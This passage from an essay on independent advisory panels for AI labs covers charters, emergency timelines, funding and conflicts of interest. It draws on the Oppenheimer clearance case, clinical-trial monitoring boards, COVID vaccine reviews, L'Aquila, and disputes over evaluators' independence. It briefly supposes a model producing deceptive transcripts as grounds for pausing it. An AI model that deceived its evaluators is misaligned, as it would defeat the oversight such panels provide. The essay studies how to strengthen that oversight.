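| | First US hydrogen bomb test | First Soviet hydrogen bomb test |
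|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Soviet Union might have been a few months ahead. York argued that this would not have mattered, because turning a prototype into a large arsenal takes years. The United States had more production capacity and many fission bombs, including a 500-kiloton design that it tested in 1952. He concluded that the common fear of disaster was "almost surely wrong".

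York's more favourable scenario depends on his view that the American test of 1952 had shown Soviet scientists that a better design existed, and perhaps given them clues through its fallout. Yulii Khariton, who led the main Soviet weapons laboratory, later denied that they had learned anything useful from the fallout. But York's worst case does not rely on the fallout, so his argument that the advice was reasonably safe still seems fairly strong. The argument is much weaker evidence that restraint would have prevented an arms race, and York himself put the chance of that at well under even.

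Secrecy made it harder for the committee to defend itself. Critics accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties because he opposed the bomb on moral grounds. The report's five-year estimate contradicts this, but the government did not declassify most of the text until 1974, seven years after his death. A lab's advisers could face similar accusations after a leak. A dated copy of their written advice, kept outside management's control, would help them respond.

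### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the AEC. In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide during the hydrogen bomb debate, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secret information, and in December the AEC, by then chaired by Strauss, suspended his clearance. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives and a false story he had told security officers during the war, but the AEC also cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

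A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. Dean had disagreed with Oppenheimer about the hydrogen bomb but testified that he was a man of "complete integrity". Rabi thought the proceedings were unnecessary, since the AEC could have stopped asking for Oppenheimer's advice. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) quotes Rabi as saying, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him period". The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by 4–1 on 29 June, with Smyth dissenting, the day before Oppenheimer's contract, and with it his access, was due to end.

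The commissioners who revoked Oppenheimer's clearance based their decision on his character and associations. The other committee members who had opposed the bomb kept their clearances, and one of them, Rabi, succeeded him as chairman. The 1949 report therefore does not fully explain why Oppenheimer lost his clearance. But the agency that judged him was by then led by a man who had fought his advice, and it had treated that advice as grounds for suspicion. Other scientists with clearances almost certainly saw the case as a warning. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision, citing a flawed process.

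### Who could silence a lab's panel?

Rabi's remark also describes the easiest way to get rid of a panel, which is to stop consulting it. In 2019 the Pentagon stopped ordering studies from JASON but did not revoke its clearances. A lab would have the same power over its advisers, because it would pay them and decide what to ask. JASON survived because other agencies wanted its work and Congress could force the Pentagon to keep it. A panel that advised only one lab would have no other customers, and probably no legislature to defend it.

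The lab could make up for some of this by paying several years of the panel's costs in advance to an outside institution, such as a university. Management could then stop consulting the panel but could not shut it down. The advisers would still be available if the directors wanted advice or if management changed its mind in an emergency. JASON could refuse DARPA's three candidates partly because it was willing to lose the contract. Advisers with secure funding or other careers could take that risk more easily.

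A lab cannot protect its advisers' clearances in the same way. If every member needed a clearance, the government could remove a critic from the panel by revoking theirs, even when the panel's question involved no classified information. So the lab should require clearances only for the few members who will handle classified material, and let a member who loses a clearance keep advising on everything else. It should also have at least two cleared members, so that the panel can still examine a classified threat if one of them loses clearance.

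## Can an outside panel give sound advice within days?

Outside experts can advise within days if they and the organisation they advise have done the time-consuming preparation beforehand. Data monitoring boards, which oversee clinical trials, do this routinely and are the closest match to what an AI lab would need. The General Advisory Committee reviewed the hydrogen bomb in a weekend, although JASON usually spends a summer on much narrower questions. The FDA's vaccine committee worked quickly in December 2020. Britain's emergency scientists in early 2020 and an Italian earthquake commission in 2009 met just as promptly, but their advice did less good, partly because officials had not prepared to use it.

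### How a data monitoring board works

A data monitoring board is an independent committee that sees a clinical trial's confidential interim results and advises the sponsor, usually the company running the trial, whether to continue, change or stop it. In a typical vaccine trial, some volunteers receive a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the company knows who got the vaccine. This prevents bias, but it also means the company may not notice if vaccinated people are falling ill more often. The board sees the results for each group separately, so it can detect the difference.

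In 1967, an advisory group recommended that the US National Heart Institute use outside committees to review early trial results, because people who had designed a trial could not be fully objective about them. Engineers who have spent months on a model probably can't be fully objective about it either.

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that every committee have a written charter. The charter lists the questions the committee will address, the recommendations it can make and the data it will receive. It also sets the quorum and the conditions for calling an extra meeting. Members should agree to the charter before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the trial enrols its first patient. Agreeing early saves time later and stops the committee or the sponsor from choosing rules to suit results they have already seen.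 The sponsor still makes the final decision, as an AI lab would after receiving its panel's advice.

The board's meetings have open and closed sessions. In the open session, the sponsor's staff report on matters such as recruitment and data quality, and the board can question them. In the closed session, the staff leave and a statistician independent of the sponsor shows the board how each group is doing. Once the board agrees on its advice, it gives this to the sponsor with only as much confidential data as the sponsor needs to make a decision. A lab's panel could work in much the same way. It needs to question the engineers, who know the model best, but it should deliberate without them. An embedded evaluator could present the evidence in place of the statistician.

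The board also needs to know in advance how much evidence would justify stopping. By the usual standard, a treatment that does nothing has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result in a single analysis. If a board analyses the growing data ten times and stops at the first significant result, the chance of stopping wrongly rises to about 19%. Boards therefore demand much stronger evidence at each interim analysis.

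*Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) describes how the committee monitored a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments. The committee would not consider recommending an early stop for benefit unless a treatment had reduced deaths by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors (a standard error measures how much a result varies by chance). A treatment with no effect produces a difference of at least three standard errors, in either direction, only about once in 370 analyses. The committee could therefore look at the data ten or even twenty times with little extra risk of error.

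Trial monitoring boards usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. A lab could agree in advance that it takes less evidence to pause a model than to clear it. It probably couldn't set a threshold as exact as three standard errors, since nobody knows how often a safe model would produce a handful of deceptive transcripts. But the RECOVERY trial's charter had no numerical stopping rule either. Under the charter, members were to judge whether the evidence on deaths was strong enough to affect treatment nationally and globally. A lab's panel could work from a similar instruction, though its members would have less experience to guide them.

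The FDA warns that a board may be of little use in a short trial, which can finish before the board meets. A sponsor that still wants a board can plan pauses, for example before each dose increase. An AI lab could schedule similar pauses before running more copies of a new model or giving it wider permissions.

### The vaccine trial pauses of 2020

In June 2020 the US government appointed one board for all the COVID-19 vaccine trials it was funding. *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, by Joffe, Babiker and other board members and staff, describes its work. The board had eleven members from four countries, and seven were enough to hold a meeting. They met by video, at weekends if necessary, and discussed individual illnesses by email between meetings. A clinician and a statistician led the review of each trial. In roughly its first ten months the board held more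 than 25 meetings, including emergency ones. The scheduled meetings lasted two or three hours.

The vaccine makers had also agreed on procedures for pausing a trial while it was still unclear whether the vaccine was at fault. On 6 September 2020, after a British volunteer fell ill, the University of Oxford and AstraZeneca stopped giving their vaccine in trials worldwide. An independent safety committee and the British regulator reviewed the case, and the British trial restarted six days after the pause, according to PBS's *Oxford and AstraZeneca resume coronavirus vaccine trial* (2020). The FDA did not let the American trial restart until 23 October, according to the University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020). Outsiders can't easily judge whether six days were enough because the trial's organisers did not release key details of the case, as Scientific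 American's *Coronavirus Vaccine U.K. Trial Restarts, but Scientists Question Lack of Transparency* points out.

Johnson & Johnson (2020) announced a similar pause on 12 October because of an unexplained illness in one volunteer. By 23 October the board had recommended resuming. The company said it had found no clear cause and no evidence that its vaccine was responsible.

Joffe and colleagues later revealed that the volunteer had received the vaccine and had developed a blood clot in a vein that drains the brain, along with a shortage of platelets. No more cases appeared in the trial. But after the public began receiving the vaccine, doctors reported several similar cases, and in April 2021 US health agencies recommended a pause that lasted ten days. Regulators have since concluded that the vaccine causes such clots, though very rarely. The board's advice in October was reasonable, because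 one illness among tens of thousands of people could easily have been a coincidence, but that illness was probably the first sign of a real side effect. A lab's panel that cleared a model after a few odd transcripts would be taking a similar risk, so it should tell the lab what to watch for afterwards.

A board can also prevent a false alarm. On 22 May 2020 the Lancet published a study of hospital records that linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to a 34% higher death rate in COVID-19 patients. The British regulator told RECOVERY's investigators to stop assigning new patients to the drug at once. The investigators asked their committee for an urgent review, which it carried out over a holiday weekend.

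The committee had better evidence than the regulator. By mid-May, RECOVERY had randomly assigned 1,387 patients to the drug and 2,813 to usual care, and the small excess of deaths among patients on the drug could have been due to chance. Recruitment continued, and the committee refused to show the regulator its confidential results on deaths. By 4 June, the day the Lancet retracted its study, the data had ruled out even a modest benefit, and the investigators stopped testing the drug the next day. Meeting the regulator's demand would have spared some patients a useless drug, but doctors would not have learned reliably whether it worked.

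In another case, RECOVERY's committee got help from a board overseeing a rival trial. On 30 October 2020 the drug company Regeneron warned that its trial's board had advised against giving an antibody treatment to the sickest patients. RECOVERY's committee reviewed its data six days later and advised continuing. The chairs of the two committees then spoke in confidence, and RECOVERY's committee stood by its advice. The final results showed that the treatment helped patients who had no antibodies of their own, however much breathing support they needed. Panels at two AI labs could also confer in confidence if their charters allowed it.

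Both accounts come from people who served on these boards and naturally think well of their own work. But the dates are public, and in each case the members reached a defensible judgement in less than two weeks.

### The AstraZeneca dispute

The American board argued publicly with AstraZeneca in March 2021. On Monday 22 March the company announced that its vaccine had reduced cases of symptomatic COVID-19 by 79% compared with a placebo. Late that night the board, which had seen more recent data, told the company and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the government agency that had appointed the board, that it was concerned about the announcement. The agency published a statement soon after midnight, according to The Week's *U.S. health officials say AstraZeneca may have skewed vaccine 'efficacy data'*.

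In its letter, the board put the figure at 69–74%, as ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reports. It also warned that decisions like the company's "erode public trust", according to National Geographic. AstraZeneca promised newer results within 48 hours, and on 25 March it published a figure of 76%, based on 190 cases of the disease instead of 141 (AstraZeneca, 2021).

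The board was right that AstraZeneca's first figure was out of date. But the updated figure was closer to the first than to most of the board's range, and AstraZeneca could fairly say that it had published an analysis planned in advance. *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine holds up in an updated analysis of trial data*, in Science News, quotes the vaccine expert Stephen Evans, who found the small drop unsurprising. The board may have been too harsh about the company's motives, but it got a better figure published within three days.

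The board could act quickly because it already had the data and a government agency was willing to publish the board's concern. A panel that could write only to the lab's managers would have had much less effect. The board also depended on the company more than these dates suggest. The Week, citing the New York Times, reports that the board had earlier postponed meetings several times because it had to ask AstraZeneca for revised reports.

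### The FDA's vaccine committee in December 2020

Pfizer and BioNTech asked the FDA for emergency authorisation of their COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020. The agency's vaccine committee met on 10 December and voted 17–4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. Moderna applied for authorisation of its vaccine on 30 November. The committee supported it on 17 December by 20–0, with one abstention, and the FDA authorised it the next day.

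The advisers spent only a day on each vaccine because the FDA's staff had already done most of the work. In June the agency had announced that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective. In October it added that companies should follow at least half their volunteers for two months after the last dose. The committee discussed these standards on 22 October, before any company had applied. After Pfizer applied, the staff spent almost three weeks checking the company's analyses against the trial data and published their own assessment two days before the meeting.

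The evidence was also unusually clear. In the main analysis of Pfizer's trial, 162 people given a placebo caught COVID-19, compared with 8 given the vaccine. Some members who voted no mainly objected to including 16- and 17-year-olds, about whom there was much less data. A lab's panel would seldom have such clear evidence, so it might need longer than a day even with equally good preparation.

Britain's regulator authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, eight days before the American committee met. It also consulted outside experts, but it had been reviewing the companies' data in batches since October instead of waiting for a complete application. A lab could save time the same way by sending test results to its panel while a model is still in training.

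### Britain's emergency scientists in early 2020

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises the British government in a crisis. It has no fixed membership, and the government's chief scientific adviser invites different experts for each emergency. When COVID-19 appeared, the government already had a plan for pandemic influenza, a standing group of epidemic modellers, and a procedure for convening SAGE. SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, two months before the national lockdown of 23 March.

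The scientists therefore had time, but they made mistakes. On 13 March they concluded that Britain had more cases than they had thought, because their modelling data were five to seven days old. This was a serious error because the epidemic was doubling every few days. The BBC reported that Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that they had been "wrong" to think they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave.

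The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on political decision-making in November 2025. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) sums up the response of the country's four governments as often "too little, too late". Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, found in *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (2025) that SAGE had given good scientific advice at great speed, but that ministers had limited its usefulness by not setting clear objectives. Scientists can't say which restrictions are enough unless they know whether ministers want to suppress an epidemic or just keep hospitals from overflowing. A lab's executives would similarly need to tell their panel what they hope to gain from using a model and how much risk they would accept.

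Hallett also thought SAGE's membership too narrow. She recommended recruiting its experts openly, as Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) notes, and including representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A chief adviser who invites people at short notice tends to call people he already knows. The Inquiry criticised ministers' use of the advice more harshly. In its response, the UK government acknowledged a failure to "turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent, methodical way". Ministers often said they were "following the science", which made it hard to tell what the scientists had advised and what the politicians had decided.

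### The L'Aquila meeting

The clearest warning about hurried advice comes from L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. In early 2009 a long series of small tremors shook the city, and a local technician alarmed residents by predicting a large earthquake. After a stronger, magnitude 4.1 tremor on 30 March, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, ordered the government's Major Risks Committee to meet there the next day, according to Physics World. In a phone call to a local official, Bertolaso described the meeting as a "media operation" to reassure the public and silence the technician, according to a report from the journal Science reproduced in Kerns (2015).

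The committee was a standing body, and the scientists at the meeting knew the region's earthquake history well. But they had a day's notice and talked for only about an hour. *The L'Aquila sentences* (EPS News, 2015) lists their main conclusions: nobody could predict earthquakes precisely, the region was among the most dangerous in Italy, and a large earthquake was no more likely in the short term than before. The first two were right, but the third is debatable, since a swarm of tremors usually makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely, though still improbable on any given day.

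The public heard a more comforting message. Before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the tremors were favourable because they released energy, a claim that is not scientifically sound. Officials held a press conference straight after the meeting, without most of the scientists, and journalists took it as reassuring. The department did not release the scientists' conclusions until after the earthquake.

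The earthquake struck early on 6 April with a magnitude of 6.3 and killed more than 300 people. Some of the bereaved said that their relatives would normally have spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, but stayed inside because of what officials had told them. In October 2012 a court convicted six experts and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's Supreme Court upheld both decisions on 20 November 2015, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). The proceedings lasted about five years.

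### Advisers' legal exposure

It took years for the six experts at L'Aquila to establish that they had committed no crime. A lab's advisers could also face legal trouble if they approved a model that later caused harm. Injured people might sue them along with the lab, and investigators might demand their notes. This risk could deter good candidates and lead advisers to raise more false alarms, since nobody is likely to sue them for recommending a delay.

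The University of Oxford, which sponsored the RECOVERY trial, agreed at the start to cover members of the trial's committee against any legal action over the work described in their charter. A lab should do the same for its panel, and should also buy insurance in case it later can't or won't pay. The cover should apply whether or not the lab followed the panel's advice.

An indemnity can pay for lawyers and damages but can't keep anyone out of prison. The best protection against a case like L'Aquila is a dated copy of the advice that records what the advisers saw and what the lab asked. That copy would also help them after a leak. The lab should promise not to describe the panel's advice in public without the panel's consent, because the scientists at L'Aquila went on trial largely over a message that officials had delivered.

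### What a lab would have to prepare

The table compares the cases by how long the advice took, what existed beforehand and what was missing.

| Case | Time taken | Already in place | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford–AstraZeneca pause, September 2020 | 6 days from the pause to the British restart | Safety committee and pause procedure | Public details of the illness |
| Johnson & Johnson pause, October 2020 | 11 days from the announcement of the pause to the planned restart | Charter, board and pause rules | Enough cases to identify the cause |
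| FDA vaccine committee, December 2020 | 20 days from Pfizer's application to the meeting, then 1 day to authorisation | Published standards and a staff review | Enough data on 16- and 17-year-olds |
| SAGE, early 2020 | 61 days from the first meeting to the lockdown | A way to convene experts, and a modelling group | Clear objectives and up-to-date data |
| L'Aquila, March 2009 | About an hour, with a day's notice | Standing committee with local knowledge | An agreed question and control of the public message |

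Outside reviews of AI labs have taken about as long as the vaccine reviews, or much longer. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, but they used that time to work out what had happened. A vaccine board starts its discussion with much of that work done. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report appeared almost four months after the date of the models it assessed, and the current embedded programmes last from six weeks to four months. A lab that had only a week could not start such a project and then ask a panel to weigh the results. It would need to have the following in place already:

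1. A charter that both sides have signed. It should say which decisions go to the panel, who may call an emergency meeting, how soon the lab must hand over documents, what the panel may recommend, and how members will combine their opinions. Members should be able to call a meeting themselves.

2. Members whom the lab has vetted, briefed and indemnified. RECOVERY's investigators began drafting their protocol on 9 March 2020, and the committee held its first meeting on 31 March, so an organisation can sometimes find good advisers within weeks. But several of these advisers had spent years on similar committees. Very few people have comparable experience of judging dangerous AI models, and a lab would need time to find and train them.

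3. Regular access to data. The panel should receive test results and reports of incidents every week or two, so that it does not begin an emergency by learning how the lab's tests work. *Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials* (2026) gives seven days as an example of how soon a board should receive data after the cutoff. That is too slow for a lab with a week to decide. RECOVERY's staff assembled the data about 48 hours before each scheduled meeting, and the committee's report had only a handful of pages on each treatment.

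4. Agreed questions, with a rough idea of what evidence would justify each answer. For the first internal use of a new model, the panel and the lab could decide in advance which kinds of deception would be grounds for a pause, and which tests the model would have to pass before the lab lifted it.

5. Deputies for both the members and the people who prepare their evidence. The American vaccine board could lose four of its eleven members and still meet. RECOVERY's committee had two statisticians who ran the same analyses separately, so they could catch each other's mistakes and one could carry on if the other fell ill. A lab's panel should have a second analyst for the same reasons, and a deputy chair in another time zone would help if a crisis began at night.

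Much of this costs little compared with training a model. The most expensive part is probably the experts' time, since they would have to read regular reports even in months when nothing went wrong. The lab could rehearse during some of those months. It could give the panel the evidence Anthropic's staff had after the first 24 hours with Mythos Preview, allow two days for a recommendation, and see which documents arrived late and which members could not attend.

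## Who is independent enough to serve?

Even a panel with a good charter, fresh data and a well-rehearsed procedure can give bad advice if its members stand to gain from a particular answer. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in AI because most people who understand the newest models work for a lab, used to work for one, or have friends who do. A lab that rejected everyone with these ties would have few candidates left, so labs have to decide which ties to forbid and how to limit the effects of the others.

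### How ties can bias advice

Most ties can bias an adviser in either direction. They can make the adviser too lenient with the lab, which is the usual worry, but they can also push the adviser towards a false alarm, meaning advice to stop or delay an action that would have been safe.

| Tie | Why an adviser might be too lenient | Why an adviser might be too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | They want the lab to renew their contract | They charge by the day and earn more from a longer review |
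| Equity | They own shares in the lab | They own shares in a rival that would gain from a delay |
| Research funding | Their students depend on the lab's grants | Their funders support work on AI dangers and expect to hear about some |
| Hopes of a job | The lab might hire them | A rival or a regulator might hire them |
| Friendship | They don't want to wreck a friend's project | A friend on the safety team is already alarmed |
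| Shared beliefs | They think this lab is more responsible than its rivals and must stay ahead | They expect a catastrophe and read unclear evidence that way |
| Dependence on access | The lab might not invite them back | They want to prove that the lab hasn't captured them |

Beliefs are the hardest of these to regulate. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on the FDA's committees from the National Academies Press, treats "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from money. In December 2011 the FDA let advisers with financial ties to the drug company Bayer vote on the safety of its contraceptives Yaz and Yasmin, but barred Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen from voting because his organisation had already advised women not to take Yaz. *Red Tape Tightrope (2014)*, a law review note, discusses the episode in its case for tighter financial rules.

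The FDA's treatment of Wolfe would be a poor model for a lab. Anyone who has studied AI risk seriously has opinions about it, so excluding people for their opinions would leave a panel of novices, or of people who agree with management. A lab would do better to appoint people who disagree, and to ask all of them beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

### What the FDA's votes show about money

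The evidence about financial ties is much better. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the votes of 1,379 members of the FDA's drug committees with the financial interests they had reported. The data covered 15 years, about 380 meetings and almost 16,000 votes.

Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had about a 63% chance of voting in its favor, compared with a baseline of about 52%. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the chance was about 84%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

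One possible reason is that a doctor who works for several companies doesn't depend much on any of them. Another is that every company wants to hire the leading experts, who may be more confident in their own judgement. Pham-Kanter could not separate these explanations, because the ties weren't assigned at random. A company may also choose advisers who already like its drug and would have voted for it unpaid. The study therefore shows that exclusive ties predict favourable votes, but not how many votes would change without the money. Whoever appoints a panel can still use those ties to judge which way a candidate is likely to lean.

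Other research found weaker effects. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval under a broader definition. The paper reports stronger evidence that members' other characteristics, such as their level of expertise, influenced votes. An earlier study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, found that removing the members with conflicts would not have changed the majority at any meeting it covered.

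Financial ties therefore probably matter less to a committee's decision than many critics assume, at least when most members don't have them. But every member of a standing panel would sit on a single company's advisory board and take its money, the arrangement Pham-Kanter found most worrying. A lab could reduce the problem by choosing people who also advise other labs or a government, though it would then have to trust them to keep its secrets from the others.

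### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

In September, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. He gave METR as an example and compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. A few days later, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check.

Gyges's first concern was friendship between METR's staff and employees of AI companies. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to those employees, and that it worked from a research centre that also housed some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR might have to as well under the same rules.

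Gyges also argued that METR, with about 35 employees, was far too small to check a company of thousands. METR's staff knew that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell use of their models. Gyges also pointed to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split from, and later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects everyone understood that the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits that this is impossible to prove.

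METR says it is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading labs. But it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Its *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which should make a job offer from Anthropic less tempting, though the labs can add equity.

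METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and wrote that the report did not "adequately support its conclusion". It objected that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. In November it disagreed with the company again over the early warning threshold. An organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published either criticism. But neither criticism required the company to stop using a model, so METR has not yet had to show its independence in the hardest kind of case.

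Gyges is right that METR cannot police the whole company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. A standing panel could manage with few people because it would advise on one decision at a time. But the objection about access applies fully to a panel, and a lab can answer it only by giving up some of its power to dismiss its advisers.

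Friendship also matters more when outsiders can't check the work. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted assessment, though it accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while working at METR, worries about relying on evaluators' opaque judgement and wants companies to publish the evidence. A panel's evidence would often have to stay private, at least at first, so the public would have to judge the panel largely by its members' character and ties.

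Other critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members think AI could destroy humanity. An adviser who believes that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic is the best company to build it could have both biases. They might be too strict about a rival's model and too lenient about Anthropic's.

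### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI, has tried to define independence for the whole field. Its open letter of September 2026 set five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators:

1. Labs should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings.
2. Each lab should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
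3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and able to speak directly to the lab's board.
4. Labs should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the lab's own highly privileged employees.

By these standards, Accenture is a doubtful choice for Anthropic because the two companies have a joint business group. Under Anthropic's narrower test, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could pass that test and still have a good reason to keep Anthropic happy.

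The letter recommends a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which the Forum published in December 2025. Under AEF-1, the company whose model is being tested must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must also publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose the conflicts relevant to each evaluation.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the standard. The standard's checklist covers staff who work for the lab or a direct competitor while evaluating the lab, but not those who recently left or hope to join. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. METR disclosed the talks, but could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous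 employment. A possible job is a particularly bad tie for an adviser because the lab can decide not to hire someone whose advice it dislikes.

The ban on control also covers only the company under test, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking that clause. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is working with OpenAI although Anthropic invested in it in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but the investment is worth knowing about because an investor may have an interest in a rival's troubles. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter than this clause when they write medical guidelines, letting an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

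Evaluators also disagree about whose money to take. Apollo Research generally charges labs a market fee that never depends on its findings, and refuses grants or investments from the labs it evaluates. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows donations from labs' employees. In 2025 these donations supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue, 32% from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests after receiving almost a third of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI's closest rival. The donations came without restrictions, and Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures. But a fixed fee is probably safer than large donations, which donors can stop without giving a reason.

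### Funding and terms of office

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, recommend protecting advisers after a company appoints them. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, they propose funding that the company cannot take back and fixed terms that end in different years. They would let the company remove a member early only for cause, such as a serious breach of the rules.

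These protections work together. A company that can't dismiss a critic might cut the whole board's budget instead, but irrevocable funding prevents that. Staggered terms stop it from replacing everyone after one unwelcome decision. But the money eventually runs out. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so the board still needed Meta's goodwill after three years. A lab could reduce this dependence by renewing its panel's funding well before it runs out.

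A member who wants a second term also has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single, nonrenewable term of perhaps four years would remove that reason and still give members time to learn how the lab works. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve only one year at a time, according to Yoshino and Lemos. They add that the trust's governing agreement is not public and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override the trust. The trust has real influence, since directors it appointed now hold a majority on Anthropic's board, but these weaknesses make it a less reliable protector of a panel's charter than it first appears.

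The two writers naturally favour the model they work under. By the board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations. As with the FDA's committees, the adoption rate doesn't prove that the board influenced Meta's decisions.

### How to choose from a small field

Strict rules are harder to apply when few people are qualified. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced jobs and funding among AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, one of METR's funders. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about similar links between oil companies and the groups that check them, and they would rightly be suspicious. But universities probably have independent experts on oil spills,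 whereas few people outside the AI labs have trained a model like the ones a panel would discuss.

Congress relaxed the conflict-of-interest rules for FDA advisory committees in 2012 because of a similar shortage. A lab will also have to accept some ties, and the available remedies differ considerably in how many experts they exclude.

**Disclosure** disqualifies nobody, so it should cover every tie, including friendships, past jobs and current job talks. But it doesn't remove a bias, and it works only if someone reads the declarations and can act on them. A panel that meets in secret should therefore tell the lab's directors about its members' ties before each meeting, and tell the public when it appoints them. METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, includes a useful test of whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

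**Recusal**, in which a member steps aside from a decision, suits ties that affect only some decisions. A member whose sister leads the team that built a model should not vote on that model, but she could still answer factual questions, as the cardiologists' rules allow. If three of seven members step aside in an emergency, the panel may have too few left to meet. The lab should check for likely recusals in advance and appoint deputies with different ties.

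**Cooling-off periods** exclude people with recent experience, which is a serious drawback in a field that changes this quickly. A ban on anyone who had worked at a lab in the past four years would exclude nearly everyone who had trained a recent model. One year might be a reasonable compromise for the lab's own former employees. A ban on joining the lab for a year after leaving the panel would do more good, since it would make a job offer less useful as a reward. The lab should pay members for accepting this restriction. Members should be forbidden to hold shares in the lab or its competitors, because they can sell them without losing any knowledge.

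**Mixed membership** is meant to keep the panelists' biases from all pointing the same way, since everyone has some bias. The panel could include a former employee of a rival, someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe, and someone who thinks it probably will. It should also include a few people from outside AI, such as a statistician or an investigator of aircraft accidents, whose careers don't depend on any lab. These outsiders would know less about models and might defer to the specialists, so the chair would have to ask for their opinions first.

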